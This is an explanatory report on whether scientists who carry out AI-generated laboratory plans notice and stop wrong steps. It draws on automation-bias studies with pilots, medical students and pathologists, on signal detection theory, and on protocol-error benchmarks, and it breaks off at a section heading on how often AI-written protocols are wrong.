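# Whether scientists question the experimental plans an AI gives them

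## Scientists who carry out experiments planned by an AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write plans for laboratory experiments. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text on request. A plan lists materials, amounts, steps and conditions such as temperature and time. The AI usually can't do the physical work, so a scientist or technician weighs, mixes, heats and measures, then types in the result, which the AI uses to write the next plan. In this report, "executor" means anyone who physically carries out a plan that another person or an AI wrote. Nobody knows very well whether executors notice wrong or strange steps in AI-generated plans, or what they do when they notice one.

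Google's Co-Scientist, a well-known case, is a group of AI agents that generate hypotheses, debate them and score them for novelty and feasibility. According to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026), researchers at Stanford's medical school used it to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, and it suggested vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. In tests on small lab-grown clusters of liver cells, the drug reduced one fibrosis-related change in the cells' DNA packaging by 91%. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that experts still chose which ideas to test in the laboratory. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness.

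AI systems differ in how much of an experiment they plan. In the vorinostat case, the AI mainly contributed the name of a drug. In a cloning study by OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, biologists followed protocols that a language model had written. This difference probably affects how much scientists check the AI's work. Scientists who receive only an idea tend to run into problems while working out the amounts and conditions, a step they can skip if they receive a complete protocol.

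Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, cite an older scheme that splits any task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the usual picture of automation, such as an aircraft on autopilot, the machine carries out the action while a person watches. In an AI-planned experiment, the machine chooses the action and a person carries it out, which at least means that someone with training can see the material at every step.

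Robots could also carry out the experiments, and in some places they already do. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service that lets scientists submit a protocol in plain language and get a price for running it on automated equipment, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. But robots can do only a narrow range of experiments, so people will still be needed for a while. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told *Scientific American* (*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, September 2026) that automated laboratories mostly handle some chemistry, that animal work is much harder, and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. In physics, AI can run and optimise existing procedures but can't yet automate the construction of a new experiment, according to *Principles and Techniques for Agentic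 Research in Experimental Physics* (2026).

### How much scientists use AI, and for what

The best recent figures cover AI use in research as a whole, including planning experiments. In September 2026, Mihai Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech released *AI in Science: Early Insights*, which combines a survey of 637 scientists with an analysis of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. According to Hall, 46.6% of the scientists surveyed use AI tools intensively in their research, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes, and 7.2% rarely or never. The team recruited through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users, so actual use could be lower.

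In the same survey, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Having many ideas and few people to test them could make a laboratory more selective about which experiments it runs, but it could also make scientists more reluctant to stop and question a step.

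Records of scientists' chatbot use suggest that planning is a small share of it. *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Anthropic's economics team and outside co-authors, sorted 207,000 research sessions by field and task. According to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude research sessions, data collection 11.5%, and forming ideas and hypotheses 4.2%. Data collection, which is roughly the physical part of research, takes up 28.6% of researchers' working time, so its share of Claude sessions is well below its share of their work.

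OpenAI's report *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing took up more than half of the average scientist's messages, but scientists exploring a new direction often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. More than two-thirds of the scientists used it to generate or refine ideas, according to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*. This figure counts people and the earlier ones count sessions, so they can both be right, since many scientists ask for ideas now and then. Both sets of figures come from companies measuring their own products, and OpenAI's report was not peer reviewed.

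Few industry leaders see AI delivering value in lab work so far. R&D World reports that in a spring 2026 survey of 300 leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group, 13% saw AI delivering value in automating scientific workflows and experiments, and 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab, where people handle liquids and living material. Even so, AI tools are starting to support this work. *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, by Mackenzie, describes how Claude Science, a research assistant that Anthropic announced in June 2026, suggests wet-lab workflows. As of late 2026, only a minority of scientists seem to carry out AI-planned experiments by hand, though no survey cited here measures this directly.

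Scientists give a mixed picture of how much they check AI output. Codreanu told Hall that, of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. In OpenAI's data, scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. Liao and colleagues counted requests for clarification, checking or revision, so the figure misses any checking that scientists do outside the chatbot. *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools* (Buntz, 2026) reports that 81% of 150 laboratory scientists would trust an AI's suggestions only if they could review the underlying evidence, but this is a stated intention, and the company that ran the survey sells laboratory software. Only 27% of researchers worldwide believe they have adequate training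 in AI tools, according to a 2025 survey that Aiken et al. (2026) cite. These findings describe habits and opinions, not what scientists do when the plan they are given contains a faulty step.

### Names for the ways checking fails

The terms for this come mostly from research on how pilots, control-room operators and clinicians work with machines. The laboratory examples below are invented.

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a chemist who would normally look up a compound's solubility in water might take the figure from the AI's plan. If the figure is right, skipping the check does no harm, and the chemist's habit of relying on the plan gets a little stronger.

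Wrong output can lead to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is doing something wrong by following the system's output. For example, a litre of ordinary saline needs 9 grams of salt, but the plan lists 90 and the technician weighs out 90. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a program that screens plans for gaps shows no warning, and the person carrying out the plan does not notice that the experiment has no untreated sample for comparison.

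*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a technician recalculates every dilution in the first week, finds thirty plans in a row correct, and stops recalculating, even though the laboratory has since switched to a different model. Light checking is not complacent if the system rarely errs and its errors delay the work by only ten minutes, because checking every line would waste the technician's time.

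*Deference* is following an instruction despite having noticed a reason to doubt it. For example, a plan might call for drying a wax sample at a temperature above the wax's melting point. The scientist finds this odd but sets the oven to that temperature anyway. A more prominent warning would not help, because the scientist already doubts the instruction.

### Five kinds of anomalous instruction

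An anomalous instruction is a step that a competent scientist would not expect, whether or not the step is bad.

| Kind | Harmless example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | Hold water at 130 °C in an open beaker | The attempt: the water boils at about 100 °C |
| Hazardous | Heat water in a tightly capped glass bottle | Ordinary safety training |
| Scientifically mistaken | Compare two plant feeds, with one group on a sunny sill and the other in shade | Knowledge of experimental design |
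| Outside the stated purpose | In a study of how fast a paint dries, measure how well it conducts electricity | Knowledge of what the study is for |
| Unconventional but right | Add a few drops of water to a reaction that chemists normally keep dry, in a case where a trace of water speeds it up | Often only the result |

Impossible steps can become hazardous when executors improvise, even though they seem safe because nobody can complete them as written. An executor might, for example, fetch a tight lid to get the water up to 130 °C. The plant experiment is worse because its failure is harder to notice. It runs smoothly and produces normal-looking numbers that are meaningless. Steps outside the stated purpose are the hardest for an executor to notice, because each may be safe and competently designed, and someone who has one page of a larger project has little to compare it with.

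The fifth kind complicates all the others. A few drops of water in a dry reaction look like a mistake to the scientist carrying out the plan, whether or not they are one. Experience doesn't settle the matter, because the better someone knows the convention, the more wrong a good departure from it will look. Yet departures are much of what scientists want from these systems, and a laboratory that rejected every surprising suggestion would lose the ideas it couldn't have produced on its own. Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Mackenzie that Claude Science often lists the three next steps he already has in mind and then a couple he had not thought of. Some of the suggestions lead nowhere, he said, which is normal in research.

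Hall points out that a reader can check a surprising mathematical proof against formal rules, while testing a surprising prediction about a protein requires someone to make the protein. So for many odd experimental steps, the only real check is to run the experiment, which is what the scientist is hesitating to do. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question such systems raise for policymakers and science funders.

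If a colleague writes a sophisticated plan, the scientist carrying it out can reasonably assume that the colleague also got the simple parts right. That assumption is less safe when an AI wrote the plan. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that leading systems did well at many expert-level tasks but failed at some easier ones, including reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long workflows. Newer models probably no longer have some of these faults, but the scientist can't easily know which ones.

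Whether an uncertain executor should stop depends on the stakes as well as the level of doubt. Stopping makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *V*, where *p* is the executor's probability that the step is wrong, *H* is the harm if it is wrong and they run it, and *V* is the value lost if it is right and they refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.5 and *V* is ten days of work. If the worst outcome is a wasted day, the comparison is 0.5 against 5, and the executor should run the step. If a bottle might burst in someone's face, and we count that harm as a thousand days, the comparison is 500 against 5, and the executor should stop. In practice, the executor can usually ask somebody, which loses less than refusing outright, so it is sensible to pause at much lower levels of doubt.

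### From noticing to stopping

People often treat human execution as a safeguard on AI-directed research, because an AI that relies on a person for lab work can't do anything that the person declines to do. This safeguard works only if the person sometimes declines, since someone who runs every step as written adds skilled labour but no protection.

Including a person in an experiment also doesn't determine what that person has the authority to do. Zheng and colleagues distinguish the authority to propose, execute, approve and stop work, and point out that different participants can hold each, so a critic may identify a problem but have no power to halt the work. They argue that approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and actually override a decision or escalate it. Without those conditions, the checkpoint risks becoming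 "ceremonial", particularly under automation bias, and the human may be blamed for outcomes they could not control. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment on people who carry out plans, but they identify a real difference between signing a plan and checking it.

For an executor to stop a bad step, three things have to happen in order. They must notice that something is off. They must then suspect the plan, rather than conclude that they have misread it or that the AI knows something they don't. And they must act on the suspicion, by refusing, pausing or raising it with someone who can halt the work. As probabilities:

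P(stopped) = P(notices) × P(doubts the plan, having noticed) × P(acts, having doubted)

If, to use invented values, executors notice 40% of bad steps, doubt the plan in 50% of those cases and stop the step in 70% of the cases where they doubt it, they stop only 14 of every 100 bad steps. The other 86 go ahead, even though none of the three values looks alarming on its own.

The formula also shows that fixing only one step does little. If better training or software made executors notice every bad step, the product would rise only to 0.35, because half of those who notice still blame themselves or trust the AI, and some of the rest keep quiet. If everyone who doubted the plan acted, it would rise to 0.20. Automation bias and complacency mostly affect the first step, and deference mostly affects the second and third, so a laboratory that addresses only one of them leaves most of the loss in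 place.

How much a rate of 0.14 matters depends on the danger. If an AI makes ten bad steps over a project, and an executor has an independent 14% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets stopped is about 78%. That may be enough to reveal that the AI is unreliable. But if the project contains only one bad step, and that step is hazardous, there is an 86% chance that the executor won't stop it.

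The same chain applies to steps that are unconventional but right, and stopping one of those is a loss. A scientist who can't tell them from bad steps will stop both at roughly the same rate, so raising all three probabilities also means losing more good steps. The goal is for scientists to stop bad steps more often than good ones.

Multiplying the three terms follows from probability theory and is valid as long as the second and third are conditional on the steps before them. The result can still be wrong if the numbers don't all describe the same people facing the same kind of anomaly. For example, multiplying a noticing rate from pilots by a speaking-up rate from nurses does not give a stopping rate for chemists.

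## What experiments show about people following wrong automated advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured automation bias by planting errors in a machine's advice and counting how many people follow them. The participants were pilots, doctors and students. None of them was carrying out an experimental plan, so applying the results to laboratory work requires some caution.

### Flight simulators

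In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment comparing people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. For half of the students, a message panel announced these events and showed what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the panel could miss events or give wrong directions, but said that the map and gauges were always accurate.

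In an experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, some students worked with an automated panel that announced events and gave directions. Out of 100 events, the panel missed six and gave a wrong direction on another six. Students with the panel overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, or 41%, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (Skitka gives the accuracy of students with the panel on these events as 65%, but her average works out to 59%.) Students with the panel also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions, or 65%, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

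The panel still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A laboratory that adopted an AI planner and tracked only its average success rate could see a similar improvement and miss that its staff had started making a new kind of mistake.

The students underrated the panel, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time, but they mostly followed its directions anyway. Students who agreed that the panel let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to follow more wrong directions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought it gave wrong directions more often tended to follow fewer of them (−0.44), though this may only mean that students who caught more errors knew about more errors. Skitka's text describes this last correlation the other way round, but the table of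 results supports the interpretation given here.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists several explanations for such results. People take mental shortcuts, put in less effort when they share a task (even with a machine), and tend to treat a computer as an authority. The article also suggests self-doubt. A pilot who sees an unexpected message may assume that he has fallen behind events rather than that the computer is wrong. Someone carrying out an AI's experimental plan makes the same inference when she reads an odd step and decides that she must have misunderstood it.

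Trained pilots did no better than the students, at least in one well-known case. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots of modern, screen-based cockpits in simulated flights with planted automation failures. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, but nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down based on the message.

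In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They thus rejected a possible defence of their actions, that ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing a healthy engine. They knew the right rule but didn't apply it during the flight. This is a reason to be careful with surveys such as Sapio's, which record what scientists say they would do.

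The false-fire trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the behaviour came from automation and how much from ordinary caution about fire. Aviation Today mentions a study by other researchers that comes closer to separating the two. Of the crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots working from a paper checklist.

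### Whether a second person helps

Laboratories often have a second person check work, and Skitka tested a similar arrangement. She gave 144 students the same simulator task, with 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did no better than the individuals. Across all the groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six events (31%) and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directions (54%). If the two members of a pair had checked independently, and each missed 31% of events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each size, a drop from 31% to 10% would have been hard to overlook. So the partners were probably not checking independently. They may have missed the same things for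 the same reasons, or each may have left the checking to the other. A parallel NASA experiment with professional pilots found that two-person crews still made these errors, but no pilots flew alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

The same experiment compared ways of getting people to check. Adding the word "Verify" to every message made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify each direction. Teaching them about omission and commission errors beforehand did help. Students taught this way followed 2.59 of the six wrong directions (43%), compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but the teaching did not reduce missed events.

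### Doctors and medical students

Prescribing software in hospitals usually checks each order and displays an alert if a drug looks unsafe for the patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when the alerts are wrong in a study titled *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 students in the last two years of medical school nine invented patients each, with a list of drugs to prescribe for each patient. Every list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct alerts for three patients and no alerts for another three. For the other three, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert for a safe one. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference with a click, and the instructions told them always to do so because the alerts were occasionally incorrect.

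The same students, with the same reference book, made 320 prescribing errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts (58.8% fewer) and 597 with incorrect alerts (86.6% more). These percentages compare raw totals, but the analysis included more patients with incorrect alerts (356) than with no alerts (324), because it left out cases where a planned interruption didn't happen. Per patient, incorrect alerts increased errors by about 70%.

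Students often made mistakes even without the alert software, prescribing the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. When the software failed to warn them, they prescribed it in 78%. They left out the safe drug in 7% of cases without the software and in 64% when a false alert marked it as unsafe. The same students also sometimes relied on the alerts too little. In 8% of the cases with correct alerts, they overrode the alert and prescribed the dangerous drug, often because the patient was already taking it or because it was a normal treatment for the condition.

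Lyell and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers in the field call this "looking but not seeing". It suggests that people can open a reference without checking the advice against it, so a log showing that an executor clicked on a source would be weak evidence that she had compared it with the plan.

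*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested practising specialists. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells in each were tumour cells. Two weeks later they estimated again, this time with a prediction from an AI program that counts cells. The predictions were the program's real output, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

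To count cases of automation bias, the team used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for a type of genetic test. They counted a case when an expert first put an image on the correct side of the threshold, then switched to the wrong side after seeing incorrect AI advice. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, correct AI advice led an expert to switch from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure, the AI turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse, but it also made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. When they had no time limit, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI's help.

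The 7% may overstate the AI's influence. Everybody did the task first alone and then with the AI, and nobody did it twice without the AI. People's estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal from one occasion to the next, so a few of the 38 reversals may have been ordinary variation that happened to move toward the AI's advice.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the AI's number pulled the experts' own, whether or not anyone crossed the line. The standard measure is the *weight of advice*:

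w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, then she has moved half of the way towards the advice, and w is 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The experts averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure limited to values from 0 to 1. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice from another person.

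Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate is sensible if the two estimates are independent and about equally good. However, the experts also moved towards the AI's number when it was poor. They moved less in those cases, but they couldn't disregard it entirely, even though they probably had some sense that it was off.

Unlike these programs, language models can give advice in fluent prose on almost any question, which makes them the closest match to an AI that writes experimental plans. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with physicians already trained to use AI. Those who received flawed advice from a language model diagnosed less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because the comparison group received sound advice rather than none, the gap reflects both the harm from bad advice and the loss of help from good advice. The result still suggests that such training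 is not enough to make people catch AI's errors.

### How large the effect is

The answer depends heavily on the denominator. This table includes only experiments that had a group or condition without the automated aid.

| Experiment | Mistake | Without the aid | With wrong or missing advice | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | Missed an event | 3% | 41% | 38 points | 13.6 |
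| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | Prescribed a dangerous drug | 49% | 78% | 29 points | 1.6 |
| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | Left out a safe drug | 7% | 64% | 57 points | 8.7 |

The differences are all large, but the ratios vary widely, mainly because they depend on how well people do alone. Students seldom missed a gauge in the red when they watched for it themselves, so the panel could multiply their error rate many times. The medical students already missed half of the dangerous drugs on their own, so their error rate could at most double.

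Summaries of the medical research give much smaller numbers. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 6% to 11% of consultations. Rosbach and colleagues also credit a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera with a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so if doctors would have been wrong in 20% of cases on their own, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

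Much of the gap between these figures and those from the simulator studies comes from the denominators. The 65% in Skitka's experiment is a share of the occasions when the advice was wrong. The 7% for the pathologists is a share of all their estimates, including the many where the error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. If, to use an invented number, only 100 of the 560 estimates had involved a correct expert and a wrong AI, 38 reversals would be a rate of 38%. For an executor facing a bad step, the relevant figure is the share of wrong advice that people follow, which is usually much higher than the headline rate.

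In the experiments that directly report how many people followed wrong automated advice, more than half did in most conditions. The share was below half only among Skitka's students who had learned about the two kinds of error. It seems reasonable to expect that people will often follow a wrong instruction from a system that is usually right, but a precise figure for laboratories would be a guess.

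### How far expertise protects

In most of the medical studies, experience helped people slightly in resisting wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms at every level of experience, but that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when the software disagreed.

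Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. At average levels of confidence, the fitted model gives a reliance of roughly 0.65 for the least experienced and 0.47 for the most experienced, so even the most experienced moved almost halfway to the AI's number. The estimate for the least experienced is uncertain because only two of the 28 participants had under five years of experience.

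In aviation, by contrast, Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. One possible reason is that people who have long used a reliable system learn that they needn't watch it. If so, people who have done a task by hand for years can check the machine's answer against their own, but they become less likely to do so the longer they work with the machine. A chemist with 20 years at the bench would be able to check an AI-generated plan, but would be less likely to after two years of good ones.

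Confidence is also a poor guide to how much people rely on the AI. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, though this result was borderline. But when they were working with the AI, those who felt more confident relied on it more. Having the AI also raised their average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. A scientist who says she is sure about an AI-generated plan may be sure because she has checked it, or only because the AI agrees with it.

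Expertise probably protects people best from wrong advice when they can use it to reach their own answer without the AI. A pathologist, for example, can look at a slide and form an estimate. Someone carrying out an experiment that nobody has run before often can't say what the right amount or temperature would be, only whether the one in the plan looks strange. I expect experience to help less there, but no experiment described here tests this.

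### What time pressure does

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The pathologists abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. However, their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

The team also concluded that time pressure made the errors more severe. In the reversed cases, the experts' answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The conclusion is plausible, but each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely within both, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2008 study in which time limits increased people's reliance on automation and a 2022 study in which time limits reduced it.

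Doing several tasks at once may matter more than time pressure. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Skitka's students had a joystick task that never stopped. But the medical students in the prescribing study had only one task and still followed the incorrect alerts, so people can follow wrong advice even when they aren't multitasking.

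Lyell and colleagues tried to make their task harder by interrupting students with a dose calculation and by giving them longer lists of drugs and more facts about the patient. Neither changed how often students followed wrong alerts, but the task may not have become much harder. Students working without alerts didn't miss significantly more dangerous drugs when the lists were longer, and after an interruption the half-finished order was still on the screen to remind students where they were.

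Giving executors in a laboratory more time might therefore help somewhat, but it is unlikely to solve the problem. An executor with all afternoon may still have less attention to spare for the plan than a pathologist with ten seconds has for one image, because the executor is also watching a timer, labelling tubes and keeping samples cold.

### From the cockpit and clinic to the bench

People in these experiments worked with a system that was usually right. They knew it could be wrong and had been told to check it, but many followed its wrong advice anyway. This basic situation is the part of the research that applies best to someone carrying out an AI-generated plan, who is in much the same position. The commission errors are the closest parallel, because a plan consists almost entirely of directions.

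However, the experiments recorded what people did in the end, so the rates can't show separately how often people noticed a problem, doubted the advice and acted on that doubt. A student who followed a wrong direction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen that it conflicted with the panel and trusted the panel, and the score is the same either way. The pilots' questionnaire answers suggest that they knew the rule, but don't show what they were thinking when the message appeared.

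Each experiment gave people something trustworthy to check against, such as a gauge that was always accurate or a drug reference they could open with one click. Someone carrying out an AI's plan in the laboratory may have a safety sheet or a published method for some steps and nothing for others. Checking therefore often takes more effort in the laboratory than it did in the experiments, which should make people check less.

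A diagnosis is often one quick judgement, but an experiment can last for days, which gives the executor many chances to reconsider. Suppose she has a 35% chance of rejecting a bad step each time she considers it, which is roughly the rate for Skitka's students. If she considers it three times before carrying it out, and the occasions are independent, the chance that she rejects it at least once is 73%. The true chance is probably lower, because someone who has read past a wrong number twice is likely to read past it again, just as a second student at the simulator failed to catch what the first one missed.

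The executor of an experiment also sees its result, an advantage that the people in these studies mostly didn't have. If the cells die or the product doesn't form, she learns that something went wrong, and over several experiments she may learn how far to trust the AI. But the result comes too late to prevent harm from a hazardous step, and she can't tell from a bad result alone whether the plan, the materials or her own technique was at fault. A flawed comparison, like the one between the two plant feeds, may not give a bad result at all.

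The stakes also differ, and it is hard to say whether this would make a scientist carrying out an AI's plan more or less careful. Nobody in a simulator could really crash, and the invented patients couldn't be harmed. The scientist might be more careful with a step that could injure her. Or she might be less careful than the medical students, who knew that they were in a study and that the alerts could be wrong, because she would be doing routine work.

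The scoring is the hardest part of these experiments to apply to laboratory work. Each experiment had a known answer, so the researchers could count every departure from wrong advice as a success. Refusing an odd instruction in the lab can't be scored that way, because some odd instructions are right.

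## Whether a scientist notices an error in a protocol

Whether a scientist catches an error in a protocol depends partly on how well she can tell wrong steps from right ones, and partly on how odd a step has to look before she examines it. A chemist who knows her subject thoroughly can miss a bad step because she assumes plans are right, while a nervous beginner may catch the same step only because he queries everything. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure these two factors separately.

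### Ability and willingness

Suppose that every step in a plan seems odd to some degree to the scientist carrying it out. Wrong steps seem odder on average, but some of them look ordinary, and some correct steps look strange. The scientist takes a second look only at steps that seem odder than a certain threshold.

Her *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average oddness of wrong steps and the average oddness of right ones, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she can't tell them apart. If her threshold is halfway between the two averages, she judges 69% of steps correctly with a d′ of 1 and 84% with a d′ of 2. Her *criterion* is the position of the threshold. Moving it changes how often she raises an alarm but not how well she can tell wrong steps from right ones.

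To work out d′, a researcher needs two numbers, the share of wrong steps that a person flags (the hit rate) and the share of right steps that she flags (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose Ana flags 80% of the wrong steps in a long plan and 29% of the right ones, while Ben flags 50% of the wrong steps and 8% of the right ones. d′ is about 1.4 for both, so they are about equally good at telling wrong steps from right ones. Ben would catch as many errors as Ana if he were willing to raise as many false alarms.

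An alarm can be as small as rereading a line or looking up a number. Whether the executor then tells a colleague is a separate question. Even at this early stage, a lack of ability and a lack of willingness need different remedies. More chemistry lessons would improve Ben's ability to tell errors from correct steps (his d′), but they wouldn't help much if he rarely queries a step because the head of his laboratory sighs whenever he asks a question.

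### What people find when they know there is an error

Researchers designed the most relevant tests of this ability for language models, and gave them to scientists mainly for comparison. Igor Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024) takes working biology protocols and makes several changes to each, only one of which ruins the experiment. The person or model has to identify that change without a list of options. Without the harmless changes, a reader could find the error by pointing at whatever looked unusual. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which used the test on several AI models, counts 11 laboratory techniques in it.

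ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions also contain a protocol with a planted error, but they give the result of the experiment and ask what would fix it. ProtocolQA is part of FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, a set of biology tests from 2024. People taking these tests could use any tools except AI chat.

Graduate students found the fatal error in about 38% of the BioLP-bench protocols, while PhD-level scientists answered about 79% of the ProtocolQA questions correctly. BioLP-bench used graduate students because its budget couldn't cover more experienced people.

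Later results from OpenAI help to explain the gap. For the safety tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA with 108 of the questions converted to short-answer form. The consensus score of 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience was 54%. The comparison is rough, because the people and the scoring also changed, but it suggests that the answer options account for a large part of the 79%. Blind guessing would add only 7 points if each question had four options, since people who knew 72% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 79%. But people can also eliminate implausible options, as FutureHouse points out, and may recognise a fix that they wouldn't have thought of.

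OpenAI also built a harder test, TroubleshootingBench, from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that weren't available online. The scientists planted errors of the kind people learn about by doing the work, such as poor mixing technique, and described the failed result. Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, so most of them found fewer than four in ten errors.

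| Test | Who took it | Knew how the experiment had failed | Answer format | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-bench | Graduate students | No | Open | 38% |
| ProtocolQA | PhD-level scientists | Yes | Multiple choice | 79% |
| ProtocolQA, rewritten by OpenAI | 19 scientists with PhDs | Yes | Open | 54% (consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs | Yes | Open | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

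The TroubleshootingBench result makes the students' inexperience a less likely explanation for the 38%. People with PhDs score about as low when the errors are subtle and the protocol is unfamiliar, even after reading what went wrong.

The tests may also measure somewhat different skills. Ivanov says that two AI models can score about the same on ProtocolQA while one finds twice as many errors as the other on BioLP-bench, and that nobody knows why. In 2024, two leading models scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA but 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench. Those models are now outdated, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat a score on any one of these tests as a measure of a person's general ability to find errors.

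BioLP-bench is closer than ProtocolQA to the situation of a scientist reading a plan before carrying it out. She has no list of possible faults and no failed result to reason back from, and the plan may contain harmless oddities. ProtocolQA is more like discussing what went wrong after an experiment has failed.

Everyone who took these tests knew there was an error to find and that silence would earn no marks, so their willingness to raise an alarm hardly mattered. An executor on an ordinary working day has no such warning and is reading the plan in order to carry it out. The 38% is therefore probably closer to the best that similar people would do by reading alone than to what they usually do. An executor does have some advantages over the test-takers, because she handles the materials and can ask the person at the next bench.

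The published scores can't be used to calculate d′ either, because they don't include a false-alarm rate. To measure that rate, a researcher would have to include some error-free protocols and count how often scientists objected to them.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested knowledge of lab hazards by giving multiple-choice questions to 50 people, nearly all of them undergraduate or graduate students with safety training in the relevant field. Working from memory, they answered 65.5% of the questions correctly on average, and the best scored 83%. Zhou and colleagues expect that experts with reference books would score almost perfectly. That is plausible, but someone carrying out a protocol has to suspect that something might be dangerous before they look it up.

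### How often AI-written protocols are wrong

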